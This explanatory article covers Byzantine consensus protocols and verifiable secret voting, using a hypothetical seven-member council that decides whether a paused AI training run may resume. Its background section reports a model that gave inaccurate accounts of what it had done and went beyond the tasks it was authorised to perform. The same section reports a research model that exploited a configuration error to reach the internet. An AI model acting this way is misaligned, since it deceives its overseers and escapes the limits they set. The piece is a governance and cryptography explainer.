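# Consensus mechanisms and cryptographic voting for collective AI safety decisions

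## Which AI safety decisions could be put to a protocol or a cryptographic vote?

A consensus protocol is a set of rules for exchanging messages that lets separate computers agree on one shared record even if some of them fail or send false information. Cryptographic voting uses related mathematics to let outsiders check the count of votes, often without learning how anyone voted. Engineers developed both for other purposes, such as digital payments and public elections. More recently, researchers have asked whether the same tools could be used for AI safety decisions, meaning decisions to permit, stop or set conditions on developing or using an AI system because of its risks. Such a decision may affect several states and companies that do not trust one another, and none of them is likely to accept a record or voting system that a rival controls.

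### Who takes these decisions now

The decisions include whether to release a model, whether to resume a training run after a pause, how dangerous a capability must be before extra precautions apply, which principles a model should follow, and which rules AI chips should enforce. A single company usually makes these decisions under its own rules.

The decision to release a model could be put to a protocol or a vote. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October, after setting the standard, running the tests and judging the results itself. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, the company's testers saw more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model, including inaccurate accounts of what it had done, and a tendency to go beyond the tasks it was authorised to perform. Saachi Jain,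 OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

OpenAI also decided by itself when to stop and restart training. In August it paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, on models intended for deployment. The pause lasted two weeks, and OpenAI said its largest planned run would stay on hold. A second pause followed in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Training resumed on 1 October, and the public learned of it on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes the new offline environments and how the company had its strongest models attack their boundaries.

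Outsiders had some part in the decision to resume, but no vote. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had patched all those that affected its production safeguards, but they said they had not verified the fixes. By then, The Straits Times also reported, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity tied to its agents. Those organisations had a stake in the decision but no formal way to express it.

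Capability thresholds are in a similar position. The August pause came partly because of early evidence that the coming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattack capability. That level comes from OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. The company was rewriting its safety rules that same month, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Legislators have some influence on these rules, though the company still writes them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the models that fall under a Californian transparency law and the EU's AI Act, and the company undertakes to revise it as regulatory requirements change.

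Developers also choose the principles used in training. Anthropic, for example, trains its models with a published "constitution", a set of principles that an AI system consults when it gives feedback on a model's answers (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*). Chip makers write the built-in software that governs what a chip will do, while governments decide where the most powerful chips may go.

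Efforts at joint oversight have not yet changed who makes these decisions. In late September President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary. Each company is to have technical controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor and an independent board committee. The companies share no auditor or test method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, but they are to meet regularly to work out standards. In December they agreed to hire their auditors by the end of 2026 and to aim for a first meeting of the board committees by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. None of these reported terms gives one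 company a say over another's model.

The American government has not filled the gap. Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force" that is to reach out to companies, consumers and public interest groups, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The federal centre that tests AI models had no permanent leader in November and had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had joined other industry leaders in September in calling for slower development, Rai notes. If companies are to keep to a common pace, somebody has to decide when one of them may proceed, and none of the arrangements above creates a joint body with that power.

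### A council of seven

A hypothetical example makes the tools easier to follow. Suppose a developer has paused a training run after a containment failure, and a seven-member council must decide whether the run may resume. The members are three states, two developers, a safety institute and a civil-society body.

The council's question is partly about whether the fixes work, which is technical, and partly about how much risk is acceptable and who should bear it, which depends on values. Allen and colleagues draw a similar line when they ask which training decisions suit community control. They think low-level choices about a model's architecture do not, but choices about its values and behaviour could, because people with different interests have a legitimate say in them. Safety tests and release thresholds fall between the two, since wider input might be valuable but the technical content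 limits how much control is practical. The council's question belongs in this middle group because a vote can settle how much risk the members will accept but cannot repair a faulty containment system.

### Four uses that are easy to confuse

Proposals for "voting on AI safety" can refer to quite different things.

| Use | Who takes part | What comes out | In the council's case |
|---|---|---|---|
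| Agreeing on one record | Known institutions, each with its own computer | One history that all of them hold | Seven identical entries: the run may resume, on stated conditions |
| Secret ballot | People, from a handful to millions | A count that outsiders can check, while single votes stay hidden | Delegates vote without their governments or employers learning how |
| Signatures that unlock something | Holders of secret keys | An action that a machine then allows | Five signatures release the key to the stored model |
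| AI models voting on an answer | Several models, or several runs of one model | One answer to a question | Seven models read the test logs, and the council receives the majority verdict |

The differences matter because a strength in one use can be a defect in another. Citizens may want to see how their state voted on the council, which a signed public record shows, but a delegate who fears reprisals needs a secret vote. When signatures unlock a machine, the machine checks only the keys, so a stolen key counts as much as a considered approval. AI models that vote represent nobody, so their majority is useful only if they tend to make different mistakes. Allen and colleagues point out that distinct models tend to fail in similar ways, and that prompts that defeat one model's safeguards carry over to others.

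The word "consensus" can also cause confusion. Computer scientists use it when the properly working computers in a network hold the same record. Diplomats use it when people agree, or at least when nobody objects aloud. The phrase "scientific consensus" suggests that the answer is right. A consensus protocol provides consensus only in the computer scientists' sense. If the council votes four to three to resume, all seven computers can hold the same entry while three members still oppose resuming. If it votes seven to nil because of a mistaken test report, the records match and the members agree, but the run is as dangerous as before.

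Blockchain oracles, the components that fetch outside data for a program, have the same limit. Allen and colleagues explain that an oracle can guarantee that a weather report came from a particular website, but not that it is raining. Similarly, the council's record could prove that a developer had signed a statement saying "we have patched the flaws", but somebody would still have to test the patches. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood much the same assurance in October.

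### The basic tools

The council's vote can be followed from the evidence to the result, with each tool entering where it does some work.

The members first need to know they have all read the same test report. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one character gives a completely different one, and with a sound function nobody has a practical way to find two different files with the same hash. If seven members compute the same hash from their copies, they hold the same report.

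Each member also has a secret key and a matching public key. The secret key produces a digital signature on a message, and anyone with the public key can check it. A valid signature shows that someone used the secret key to sign that exact text. It doesn't show that the right person held the key or signed freely, so others have to take that on trust.

Members who vote in turn can wait to see what the others do. A commitment prevents this by publishing a value that fixes a hidden piece of data, so that nobody can change the data later without detection. To commit to a vote *v*, a member picks a long random number *r* and publishes *c* = H(*v*, *r*), where H is a hash function. Once all seven values are public, the members reveal *v* and *r*, and everyone recomputes the hashes. Without the random number, anybody could hash "yes" and "no" and see which one matched. Members could still refuse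 to reveal their votes, so the council would need a rule for those who do. The council could also commit to a capability threshold before testing began, which would expose any attempt to move the threshold once the results were in.

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. A delegate could prove "I am one of the seven and have not yet voted" without revealing which one. Developers could use such proofs to answer questions about a secret model. In the scheme that Allen and colleagues describe, the developer publishes an output *y* and commitments to an input *x* and the model's weights θ, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The developer then proves that *y* = *f*<sub>θ</sub>(*x*), where *f* is the model's computation. The council learns that the committed model produced this output, and the weights stay private. However, blockchain developers often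 use "zero-knowledge" for proofs that are merely short and quick to check, which may hide nothing. Also, a proof that a piece of code is safe does not show that the system now running uses that code.

The decision needs a rule, such as k-of-n approval, under which at least *k* of *n* named parties must approve before something happens. With five-of-seven approval, any five members can permit the run, and any three can block it by withholding their signatures (in general, any *n* − *k* + 1 can block).

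The result then has to be recorded, for example on a blockchain, which is a shared, append-only record kept by many computers that agree on its contents through a consensus protocol. Each new block of entries contains the hash of the previous block, so a change to an old entry would show in every later block. A blockchain does not by itself keep anything confidential, so a council that wrote its votes to one without further protection would be holding an open ballot.

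A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain and executed by the computers that maintain it. Such a contract could count the council's signatures and mark the run as permitted once it has five. All those computers repeat every calculation, which makes tampering difficult but would make running a large AI model on them prohibitively expensive. The model therefore runs elsewhere, where the contract cannot directly control it. A group whose rules and votes run through smart contracts is called a decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO. DAOs usually weight votes by the number of tokens a participant holds, so the council would be unusual in giving each member one vote.

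Most of these tools rely on certain mathematical problems being too hard to solve in practice, an assumption that came into some doubt in late 2026. The US National Security Agency warned that unspecified discoveries by AI companies posed "a significant threat" to cryptographic systems, according to iTnews' *Tech vendor coalition sounds encryption alarm*. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others urged organisations to move quickly to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers. In a separate statement, the agency and two other government bodies judged that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". What the companies had found remained unclear, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, so it is hard to say which statement is more accurate. A council that needed its signatures to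 remain convincing for decades would at least need a way to replace its algorithms.

### How far the idea has got

The survey by Allen and colleagues, many of them from the Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3), gives the fullest account of adoption so far. In the August 2026 revision, they conclude that community governance of AI alignment, the effort to make models behave in line with human values, has been "explored but not put into practice". One difficulty is combining the values of groups that disagree. The other is that AI companies are centralised and have little incentive to give up control. Even those that adopted unusual structures to protect a social purpose have proved vulnerable to pressure from the large stakeholders that supply their computing power.

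That finding concerns wide participation in how developers train models, so it does not directly rule out a small council of states and companies. But such a council would face much the same commercial obstacle. Allen and colleagues see limited reason for established developers to cede control unless regulators press them or doing so gives them a competitive advantage. Even the blockchain firms Modulus Labs and Giza, which are exploring DAO structures for networks that run AI models and prove the results, have limited governance to the network's technical settings and excluded the models themselves.

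## How does a consensus protocol bring parties who distrust one another to a single record?

After the council votes, its seven computers should all hold the same entry. A member who lies to some of the others can prevent that. Suppose four members vote to resume the run and two vote against, while the seventh tells three of the others "yes" and three "no". Under five-of-seven approval, those told "yes" record a permission and those told "no" record a refusal, although each of them counted correctly. Computer scientists call this a Byzantine fault, a failure in which a participant may do anything, including telling different parties different things. A computer that crashes does less damage because it doesn't mislead anyone about how it voted.

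### The Byzantine generals

Lamport, Shostak and Pease gave the fault its name in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982). They imagined the divisions of an army camped around a city. The generals can communicate only by messenger and must settle on one plan, attack or retreat, but some of them are traitors. Each general in turn acts as commander and sends his vote to the others, who act as his lieutenants. All loyal lieutenants must then use the same vote for him, and if he is loyal, it must be the vote he sent.

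Three generals cannot be sure of agreeing on an order if one is a traitor. Suppose Lieutenant 1 receives the order "attack", and Lieutenant 2 tells him that the commander said "retreat". Either Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander sent two different orders, and Lieutenant 1 sees the same messages in both cases. He has to attack, since the commander may be loyal. But if the commander is the traitor, Lieutenant 2 did receive "retreat" and has to retreat for the same reason, so the two loyal lieutenants do opposite things.

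Adding a fourth general solves the problem. Each of the three lieutenants passes the order he received to the other two, then follows the majority of the three orders he has. If one lieutenant lies, his false report is in the minority. If the commander is the traitor, the three loyal lieutenants end up with the same three orders and make the same decision, retreating if there is no majority.

In general, *n* generals can cope with *f* traitors only if *n* is at least 3*f* + 1. Lamport and colleagues derive this from the case of three generals and one traitor, which has no solution. If 3*f* generals could cope with *f* traitors, three generals could cope with one by each playing the parts of a third of the larger group. The council has seven members, so it can tolerate two faulty ones. With six members it could tolerate only one, and it would need ten to tolerate three. The same bound applies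 when the generals need only approximate agreement, such as attacking within ten minutes of one another. A council setting a limit on computing power therefore could not tolerate more faulty members by letting its members' figures differ slightly.

All this assumes that a traitor can misreport what somebody else said. Digital signatures prevent that. If the commander has signed both "attack" and "retreat", the lieutenants can compare the two orders and know that he is the traitor. Lamport and colleagues' solution with signatures handles any number of traitors, but the generals must be able to tell when a message is missing, which in practice means knowing the maximum time a message can take. In *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, Castro and Liskov (1999) warn against relying on a known maximum where somebody may attack the network. An attacker can delay a healthy computer's messages until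 the others treat it as faulty, which is usually easier than breaking into it. For a council whose members communicate over the internet, signatures therefore help catch liars, but the limit of two faulty members out of seven still applies.

### Why the council needs five confirmations

A quorum is the number of participants whose agreement makes a decision final. A longer version of the same work, Castro and Liskov's *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Proactive Recovery* (2002), explains how large it must be. If *f* computers may never answer, the rest must be able to go ahead after hearing from *n* − *f*, which for the council is five. Any two groups of that size have at least *n* − 2*f* members in common, here three. Up to *f* of those may be liars, which leaves at least *n* − 3*f* honest ones, here one. ("Honest" only means that a member's computer follows the protocol.)

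In a group of seven with at most two faulty members, two conflicting entries cannot both receive five confirmations. If five members had confirmed "the run may resume" and five had confirmed "the run stays paused", at least three would have confirmed both. At least one of those three would be honest, and an honest member never confirms two conflicting entries.

The protection fails if three members collude. They can split the four honest members into two pairs by delaying messages between the pairs. The colluders then confirm "resume" with one pair and "stay paused" with the other, so both records have five valid confirmations. If the confirmations are signed, anyone who compares the two records will find three keys that signed both, but by then the developer may have restarted the run.

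Three members can also block every decision by doing nothing. The remaining four are one short of the five needed, so the council can't record a decision, however its members voted.

A different quorum would trade one of these dangers against the other. *ZLB, a Blockchain Tolerating Colluding Majorities* (2023) gives the conditions for a quorum of *h*. Conflicting records are impossible while the number of colluders stays below 2*h* − *n*, and decisions remain possible while no more than *n* − *h* members are silent. For seven members this gives:

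| Quorum | Colluders the council can withstand | Silent members the council can withstand |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 4 | 1 |
| 7 | 6 | 0 |

A fully Byzantine member can either lie or fall silent, so it counts in both columns, and only a quorum of five tolerates two such members. A council that feared a forged permission much more than a delay might still prefer a quorum of six. Two members could then stop all business if their computers were down, or if they claimed they were.

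The quorum is also separate from the approval rule, although both are five here. The approval rule counts members who favour resuming, while the quorum counts computers that confirm what the entry says. A member that voted against should still confirm that the result was five to two, but it may refuse. With five-of-seven approval, refusals would not keep the result off the record, because the five supporters can confirm it themselves. If the council decided by simple majority, three members who lost a four-to-three vote could block the entry by switching off their computers. This is a reason to set the approval threshold no lower than the quorum.

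### Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance, step by step

Castro and Liskov designed a protocol, usually called PBFT, that works over the internet and satisfies the 3*f* + 1 bound. Each member runs a computer that keeps a full copy of the record. One computer leads at a time, and the members take turns in a fixed order. Suppose the safety institute's computer is leading when a member submits the result of the vote, and the next free place in the record is number 12. The place matters because the run stays stopped if "pause" comes after "resume", but continues if the order is reversed.

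1. **Pre-prepare.** The leader assigns number 12 to the entry and sends the number and the entry's hash to the other six computers.
2. **Prepare.** Each of the six checks the signatures and makes sure that it has not already accepted a different entry as number 12 from this leader. If all is well, it tells everyone that it accepts. Once a computer has the leader's message and four matching acceptances, which may include its own, it holds proof that five computers accept the entry as number 12.
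3. **Commit.** The computer announces that it holds this proof. When it has collected five such announcements, again including its own, it treats the entry as final and acts on it once all earlier entries are complete.

The member who submitted the result waits for three identical replies. At most two computers can send false replies, so at least one of the three comes from an honest computer.

The commit step preserves accepted entries if the leader fails. The prepare step already stops a leader from getting two different entries accepted as number 12, but if only one computer had collected its proof when the leader broke down, the next leader might not receive that proof and could give number 12 to something else. After five commit announcements, at least three honest computers hold the proof, and any five computers that the next leader consults must include at least one of them.

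A dishonest leader cannot forge the council's decision but can delay it for a while, so the computers use timers to decide when to replace the leader. Each computer starts a timer when it receives a request. If the timer runs out before the request goes through, the computer stops accepting the leader's messages and asks for a change. The next leader needs such requests from five computers, including itself. It must carry over every entry for which they supply proof, and the others repeat its working to check that it has. Two faulty members cannot force a change alone, and because the leadership rotates, at most two faulty leaders can serve in a row. Each failed attempt doubles the waiting time so that the computers do not keep mistaking a slow network for a bad leader.

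The extra messages slow the system surprisingly little. Castro and Liskov built a shared file system on the protocol and found it only 3% slower than a standard one that kept a single copy. The 2002 version, with four or seven computers, ran between 2% faster and 24% slower than ordinary systems. Part of the speed came from replacing most signatures with message authentication codes, which are quicker to compute but rely on a secret that two computers share, so they can't prove to a third party who sent a message. A council that takes a few decisions a month doesn't need that speed and should sign everything so that auditors and courts can check the record later.

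Two assumptions behind the protocol matter more to the council than its speed. One is that computers fail independently. Castro and Liskov see little benefit in keeping several copies if one software error can hit all of them at once, and they suggest using different administrators, locations and programs. If all seven members bought the same system from one supplier, a single flaw could turn two tolerable faults into seven. (The same worry applies to deVadoss and Artzt (2025), who in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* propose running such a protocol among AI models.)

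The other assumption is that at most two members are faulty, which in the original version must hold for the whole life of the system. An attacker who broke into one computer a year would exceed that limit in the third year. The 2002 version restores each computer at regular intervals, whether or not anyone suspects a problem, so the limit applies only to faults within a short window, possibly a few minutes. This helps against hackers but not against a government that has decided to cheat, because it can keep cheating after its computer is restored.

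### A safe record may still get stuck

Safety means that two honest computers never finalise conflicting entries, and liveness means that a valid request is eventually processed. PBFT guarantees safety however slow the network is, as long as no more than two of the seven members are faulty. It guarantees liveness only if message delays do not keep growing faster than the computers extend their waiting times.

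A consensus protocol needs more than reliable message delivery to guarantee a decision when a computer may fail. *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) proves that no deterministic protocol can do so if even one computer may stop and messages may take any length of time to arrive. The computers in this model have no clocks, so they cannot tell a stopped computer from a slow one. The result holds even if no computer sends false messages.

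Fischer and colleagues first show that, for some set of initial votes, the result is still open. Otherwise there would be two sets of votes that differed in only one member's vote, one certain to end in "yes" and the other in "no". If that member's computer stopped at the start, the others could not tell the two sets apart, yet they would have to reach opposite results. Fischer and colleagues then show that from any open position, the next waiting message can arrive at a moment that leaves the result open again. Repeating this forever gives a run in which every message arrives and nobody ever decides.

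They did not think this ruled out working systems, but it meant that designers had to assume something about timing or accept a weaker promise, such as a decision with probability 1. PBFT makes a mild assumption about timing. A council could make a stronger one, but it would then tolerate fewer faults when the assumption failed. *Validity in Network-Agnostic Byzantine Agreement* (2024) gives the requirement as *n* > 2*t*<sub>s</sub> + *t*<sub>a</sub>, where *t*<sub>s</sub> is the number of faults a protocol tolerates when messages arrive on time and *t*<sub>a</sub> the number it tolerates when they don't. Seven members could thus tolerate three faults when messages arrive on time, but they could then not tolerate even one when messages are late.

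The effect of a stall on AI safety depends on what happens during it. The council's training run is already paused, so if three members fall silent, it stays paused and the result is delay. If the council instead had to vote to stop a model already in use, the same three members could keep it running by not answering. An attacker could do the same by flooding the network. The council can reduce this danger by issuing permissions that expire on a fixed date, which end without a quorum. The generals' protocol has a similar precaution, in which lieutenants who receive no order retreat.

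### Open blockchains and the price of influence

So far the council has had a list of seven members, and every quorum is a fraction of that list. Open blockchains such as Bitcoin have no such list, because anyone may join. If each computer had one vote, an attacker could gain extra influence by running thousands of them. Posing as many participants in this way is called a Sybil attack. *Permissionless Consensus* (2023) proves that agreement is impossible in a fully open system, however small the share of dishonest players, unless something limits their combined resources.

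Proof of work uses computing power as that resource. Computers race to find a number that, combined with the next block of entries, gives a hash below a set target. They can only guess, so someone with a tenth of the network's computing power adds about a tenth of the blocks. Someone with more than half can eventually outpace everyone else and replace recent entries. In proof of stake, participants lock up tokens as a deposit and gain weight in proportion to the amount. If a decision needs two thirds of the stake, a holder of more than a third can prevent any decision. Creating extra identities adds no weight under either method, because the attacker still has to buy the machines or the tokens.

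Influence then depends on spending. This may be acceptable for a currency, whose largest holders have much to lose if the system fails. But it would undo the council's basic agreement that the civil-society body has the same vote as a state. A developer that expected to earn billions from the paused model could treat a controlling stake as a business expense.

A closed group of seven would find it hard to match the availability of open systems. Allen and colleagues note that Bitcoin has had no major outage for well over a decade, although other blockchains have had several, and that such systems aim to stay available even when an adversary controls some of the computers that run them. But the council has no unknown participants. Its seven institutions have names, addresses and legal representatives, and can exchange public keys at a meeting.

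### Agreement is not a vote count

A consensus protocol can bring seven computers to agree on a value that most of them did not propose. Besides agreeing and finishing, the usual definition only requires a protocol to satisfy a validity condition, which *On the Validity of Consensus* (2023) treats as a function from the participants' inputs to a set of permitted results. The most common condition only requires that if all honest members start with the same value, they end with it. If four honest members want the run to stay paused and one wants it to resume, this condition permits "resume" as the result.

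Xu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Exact Fault-Tolerant Consensus with Voting Validity*, proposed a condition closer to an election. Voting validity requires the output to be the option with the most votes from honest computers. In their example, seven honest computers out of ten vote 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2 and 3, so the output should be 0. The three faulty computers all vote 1, so every honest computer sees five votes for 1 and three for 0.

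They prove that no protocol can guarantee voting validity when the leading option is ahead by *t* votes or fewer among honest members, where *t* is the number of faults the protocol must tolerate. This is because *t* faulty members can all back the runner-up, and their votes look like any others. For the council, *t* is two. If three honest members want to stay paused and two want to resume, two faulty members can make the vote four to three for resuming. An honest majority of four to one is safe, because the faulty members can only narrow it to four to three. The bound is the same if the faulty computers only crash, since a computer may stop after some members have received its vote.

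Xu and colleagues also offer a protocol for cases where a wrong answer is worse than none. A computer supports an option only if that option leads by more than *t* votes. Any result is then the true choice of the honest members, but the protocol may not reach one. With seven votes on a yes-or-no question, a lead of more than two means at least five to two, which is the council's approval rule. A permission that gets five votes always has the support of at least three of the five honest members. However, the protocol is guaranteed to reach a decision only when all five honest members agree, because two faulty members can turn a four-to-one majority into an inconclusive four to three.

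How much this matters to the council depends on what counts as a fault. In the mathematical model, a faulty member's vote is noise that should not affect the result. On a real council, the rules allow a state to vote for selfish reasons, and the others have no right to discount its vote. Xu and colleagues also assume that honest members do not lobby one another, which is unlikely to hold for diplomats. Their bound is a better guide to what might happen if somebody broke into two members' computers and voted in their names.

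### What a small council should use

PBFT by itself settles which entry comes next, and the entry is whatever somebody proposed. Xu and colleagues object that such protocols give members other than the proposer no way to express a preference. The council can solve this by using the protocol to record ballots and a fixed counting rule to decide the result. Each member submits its signed vote as a separate entry. When voting closes, all honest computers hold the same ballots in the same order, so they reach the same total. If a leader leaves out a ballot, the other members' timers expire and they replace it as leader. A leader could also try to close the vote before an unwelcome ballot arrives, so the computers should reject a closing entry that comes before the announced time. Voting should stay open for days so that a member whose ballot went missing can resend it under another leader.

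A PBFT-type protocol with a fixed membership list is therefore the better choice for seven named institutions. It preserves one vote per member, makes a decision final within a few exchanges of messages, and tolerates any behavior by any two members. The council would need a quorum of five, signatures on every message, separately run computers with different software, and permissions that lapse unless members renew them. The members would still have to negotiate who belongs to the council and how to replace a member, because no protocol can settle those questions for them.

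The council would also have to check what goes into the record, because a mistaken test report is still mistaken when all seven copies match. Lamport and colleagues recommend using several separate sensors for important inputs, such as more than one radar in a missile defence system. Similarly, the council could have a second laboratory test the containment system without relying on the developer's report. This protocol alone also cannot keep a delegate's vote secret, because every computer on the council can read the entries it stores and, as Castro and Liskov acknowledge, a faulty computer may leak them.

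## How can a vote be secret while its count can still be checked?

A secret voting scheme encrypts the votes before they enter the council's shared record. Anyone can still check that the announced total matches the seven encrypted ballots.

### One ballot from registration to audit

Suppose the safety institute's delegate wants to vote against resuming the paused run. In a typical modern scheme, her vote would be handled like this:

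1. **Eligibility.** The council publishes seven public keys, one for each delegate. She signs her ballot with the matching secret key, so outsiders can see that she voted and that she voted only once.
2. **Encryption.** Her device encrypts "no" as 0 ("yes" would be 1) with the election's public key. Several trustees each hold a share of the secret key that decrypts it.
3. **Proof of validity.** The device adds a zero-knowledge proof that the ballot contains 0 or 1. Without this proof, a delegate could encrypt 5 and carry the vote alone.
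4. **Posting.** The ballot goes on a public bulletin board, an append-only list that anyone can read. The council's shared record could serve as the board.
5. **Tally.** Anyone can combine the ballots into a single encryption of the total.
6. **Joint decryption.** Enough trustees use their shares to decrypt the total and leave the separate ballots alone.
7. **Audit.** Observers check the signatures and proofs, and repeat the tally.

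The proof of validity must show that one of two claims is true without revealing which. The device answers two challenges, one for the claim that the ballot contains 0 and one for the claim that it contains 1. It can choose one challenge itself, which lets it prepare a valid answer even if that claim is false. A hash function then fixes the other challenge, which the device can answer only if that claim is true. Observers see two valid answers and can't tell which challenge the device chose.

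### Adding seven votes without decrypting any of them

Exponential ElGamal, a common way to encrypt such ballots, puts the vote in an exponent. Multiplying two powers of the same number adds their exponents, so multiplying the encrypted ballots adds the votes.

A toy version works with remainders after division by *p* = 23. Its base is *g* = 2, whose powers repeat after eleven steps because 2<sup>11</sup> = 2048 leaves a remainder of 1. Let the secret key be *x* = 7. The public key is then *h* = 2<sup>7</sup> = 128, which leaves 13. To encrypt a vote *v*, a device picks a random number *r* and posts the pair

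(*a*, *b*) = (*g*<sup>*r*</sup>, *g*<sup>*v*</sup> · *h*<sup>*r*</sup>).

| Member | Vote | *r* | Posted ballot (*a*, *b*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 1 | 4 | (16, 13) |
| State B | 1 | 2 | (4, 16) |
| State C | 0 | 9 | (6, 3) |
| Developer A | 1 | 6 | (18, 12) |
| Developer B | 1 | 10 | (12, 9) |
| Safety institute | 0 | 5 | (9, 4) |
| Civil-society body | 1 | 7 | (13, 18) |

The public sees who posted each ballot but not the vote or the random number *r*. The five "yes" ballots all look different because each device picked a different *r*.

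Multiplying the seven first numbers gives 12, and multiplying the seven second numbers gives 6, both as remainders. The pair (12, 6) is an encryption of the total. To decrypt it, the trustees compute 12<sup>7</sup>, which leaves a remainder of 16, and divide 6 by 16. In this arithmetic the answer is 9, because 9 × 16 = 144, which leaves 6. Since 2<sup>5</sup> also leaves 9, the total is five votes for resuming the run, the minimum for five-of-seven approval.

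Anyone could break the toy version by trying all eleven possible keys. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, or elliptic curves of similar strength, which make that search infeasible. The total is still easy to find because it cannot exceed the number of voters.

### Splitting the key

Whoever holds the key 7 can decrypt each ballot as easily as the total, so no one person should have it. Shamir secret sharing divides a secret, such as this key, among several people so that a set number of them can recover it together, while any smaller group learns nothing about it.

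A 2-of-3 split can use the line *y* = 7 + 3*x*, which crosses the vertical axis at the secret, 7. The three trustees receive the line's heights at *x* = 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16. Any two of them can draw the line through their points and read off the 7. One trustee alone cannot find the secret, because a line through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. A 3-of-*n* split uses a parabola, which three points determine, and in general a *k*-of-*n* split uses a polynomial of degree *k* − 1 (Ethereum Foundation, 2014).

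Real schemes use remainders here too, so that the size of a share gives no hint of the key. With remainders after division by 11, the shares become 10, 2 and 5. The trustees can then decrypt the total without putting the key together, which is a form of threshold cryptography. The first trustee raises 12 to the power of her share and publishes the remainder after division by 23, which is 2. The second does the same with his share and publishes 6. The key is 7, the remainder when 2 × 10 − 2 = 18 is divided by 11, so anyone can square the first result and divide by the second, again using remainders after division by 23, to get 16, the same number that the full key produced. Each trustee also proves that they used their true share. The trustees can even create the key jointly, by each choosing a random line and adding up the shares, so that nobody ever knows the whole key.

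The council would have to decide how many of the *n* trustees, *k*, must cooperate to decrypt the result. Any *k* of them could also secretly decrypt a single ballot, and if more than *n* − *k* lose their shares or refuse to help, nobody learns the result. A lost share has already ruined a real election. If the council's seven members were their own trustees and five were needed to decrypt, three who expected to lose could prevent the count. Outside trustees, such as courts or universities in different countries, would have less reason to do so.

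### Mixing ballots instead of adding them

Addition works well for yes-or-no questions but is less useful when delegates rank several options or write their own conditions for resuming the run. A mix-net, which David Chaum proposed in 1981 for anonymous email, handles these ballots by hiding who sent each one.

Each server in a series changes the appearance of every ballot without changing the vote, shuffles the list and passes it to the next server. In the toy system, a server can multiply State A's ballot (16, 13) by an encryption of zero, such as (2, 13). The result is (9, 8), which still decrypts to "yes" but no longer matches anything on the board. Each server publishes a zero-knowledge proof that it did not replace or drop any ballots. After the last shuffle, the trustees decrypt the ballots one by one. As long as at least one server keeps its shuffle secret, nobody can link a decrypted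 ballot to a delegate.

However, a mix-net reveals every complete ballot, and a ballot can identify its voter. A bully could order a delegate to rank nine options in an unusual sequence, then look for that sequence in the results. For the council's yes-or-no vote, adding the votes is safer because it reveals only the total.

### What voters and outsiders can check

End-to-end verifiability means that voters can check that the system recorded their own ballot and anyone can check the count. It involves three checks:

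- **Cast as intended:** the encrypted ballot contains the vote that the voter chose. An infected device could encrypt "yes" when the delegate pressed "no". In one common test, the device first shows the encrypted ballot, and only then does she decide whether to cast it or open it. If she opens it, the device reveals *r* and she repeats the encryption on another device. She then discards that ballot and makes a new one.
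- **Recorded as cast:** the ballot on the board is the one she sent. She compares its hash with the hash that her device gave her.
- **Tallied as recorded:** the result matches the ballots on the board. Anyone can repeat the multiplication and check the trustees' proofs.

The first check is much weaker for seven voters than for seven thousand. If malware changed hundreds of votes in a large election, at least one affected voter would probably open a ballot and detect it. On the council, malware might need to change only one vote, and if that delegate opens a ballot half the time before casting, she has an even chance of catching it. Delegates should therefore open several ballots before casting, and the device should not be able to predict how many.

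Helios and Belenios put these ideas into practice. Ben Adida introduced Helios, a web-based voting system, in 2008. Its first version used a mix-net, and later versions add up the votes while they are still encrypted. Belenios, developed in France by Inria, CNRS and the Université de Lorraine, builds on Helios and splits the decryption key among trustees. A separate registrar gives voters signing credentials, so the server can't add ballots for people who didn't vote unless the registrar helps. The Ethereum Foundation notes that academic and other institutions use Belenios widely.

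A small group can do without trustees. In the Open Vote Network, which Hao, Ryan and Zieliński designed in 2010 for groups the size of a board, every pair of members derives a secret number from their keys. One adds it to their vote and the other subtracts it from theirs. Combining all the ballots cancels these numbers and leaves only the total. But if one member fails to vote, some numbers don't cancel and the count fails. The last member to vote can also work out the total of the others' votes before choosing how to vote. A council whose members may want to obstruct a vote would be better off with trustees.

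### When a check becomes a receipt

A voter can use the random number that hides her vote to prove how she voted. If State A's delegate tells a briber that she used *r* = 4, the briber can encrypt "yes" with that number, get (16, 13) and find the same pair beside her name. Helios has this weakness, so it suits elections in which few people would pay or threaten voters.

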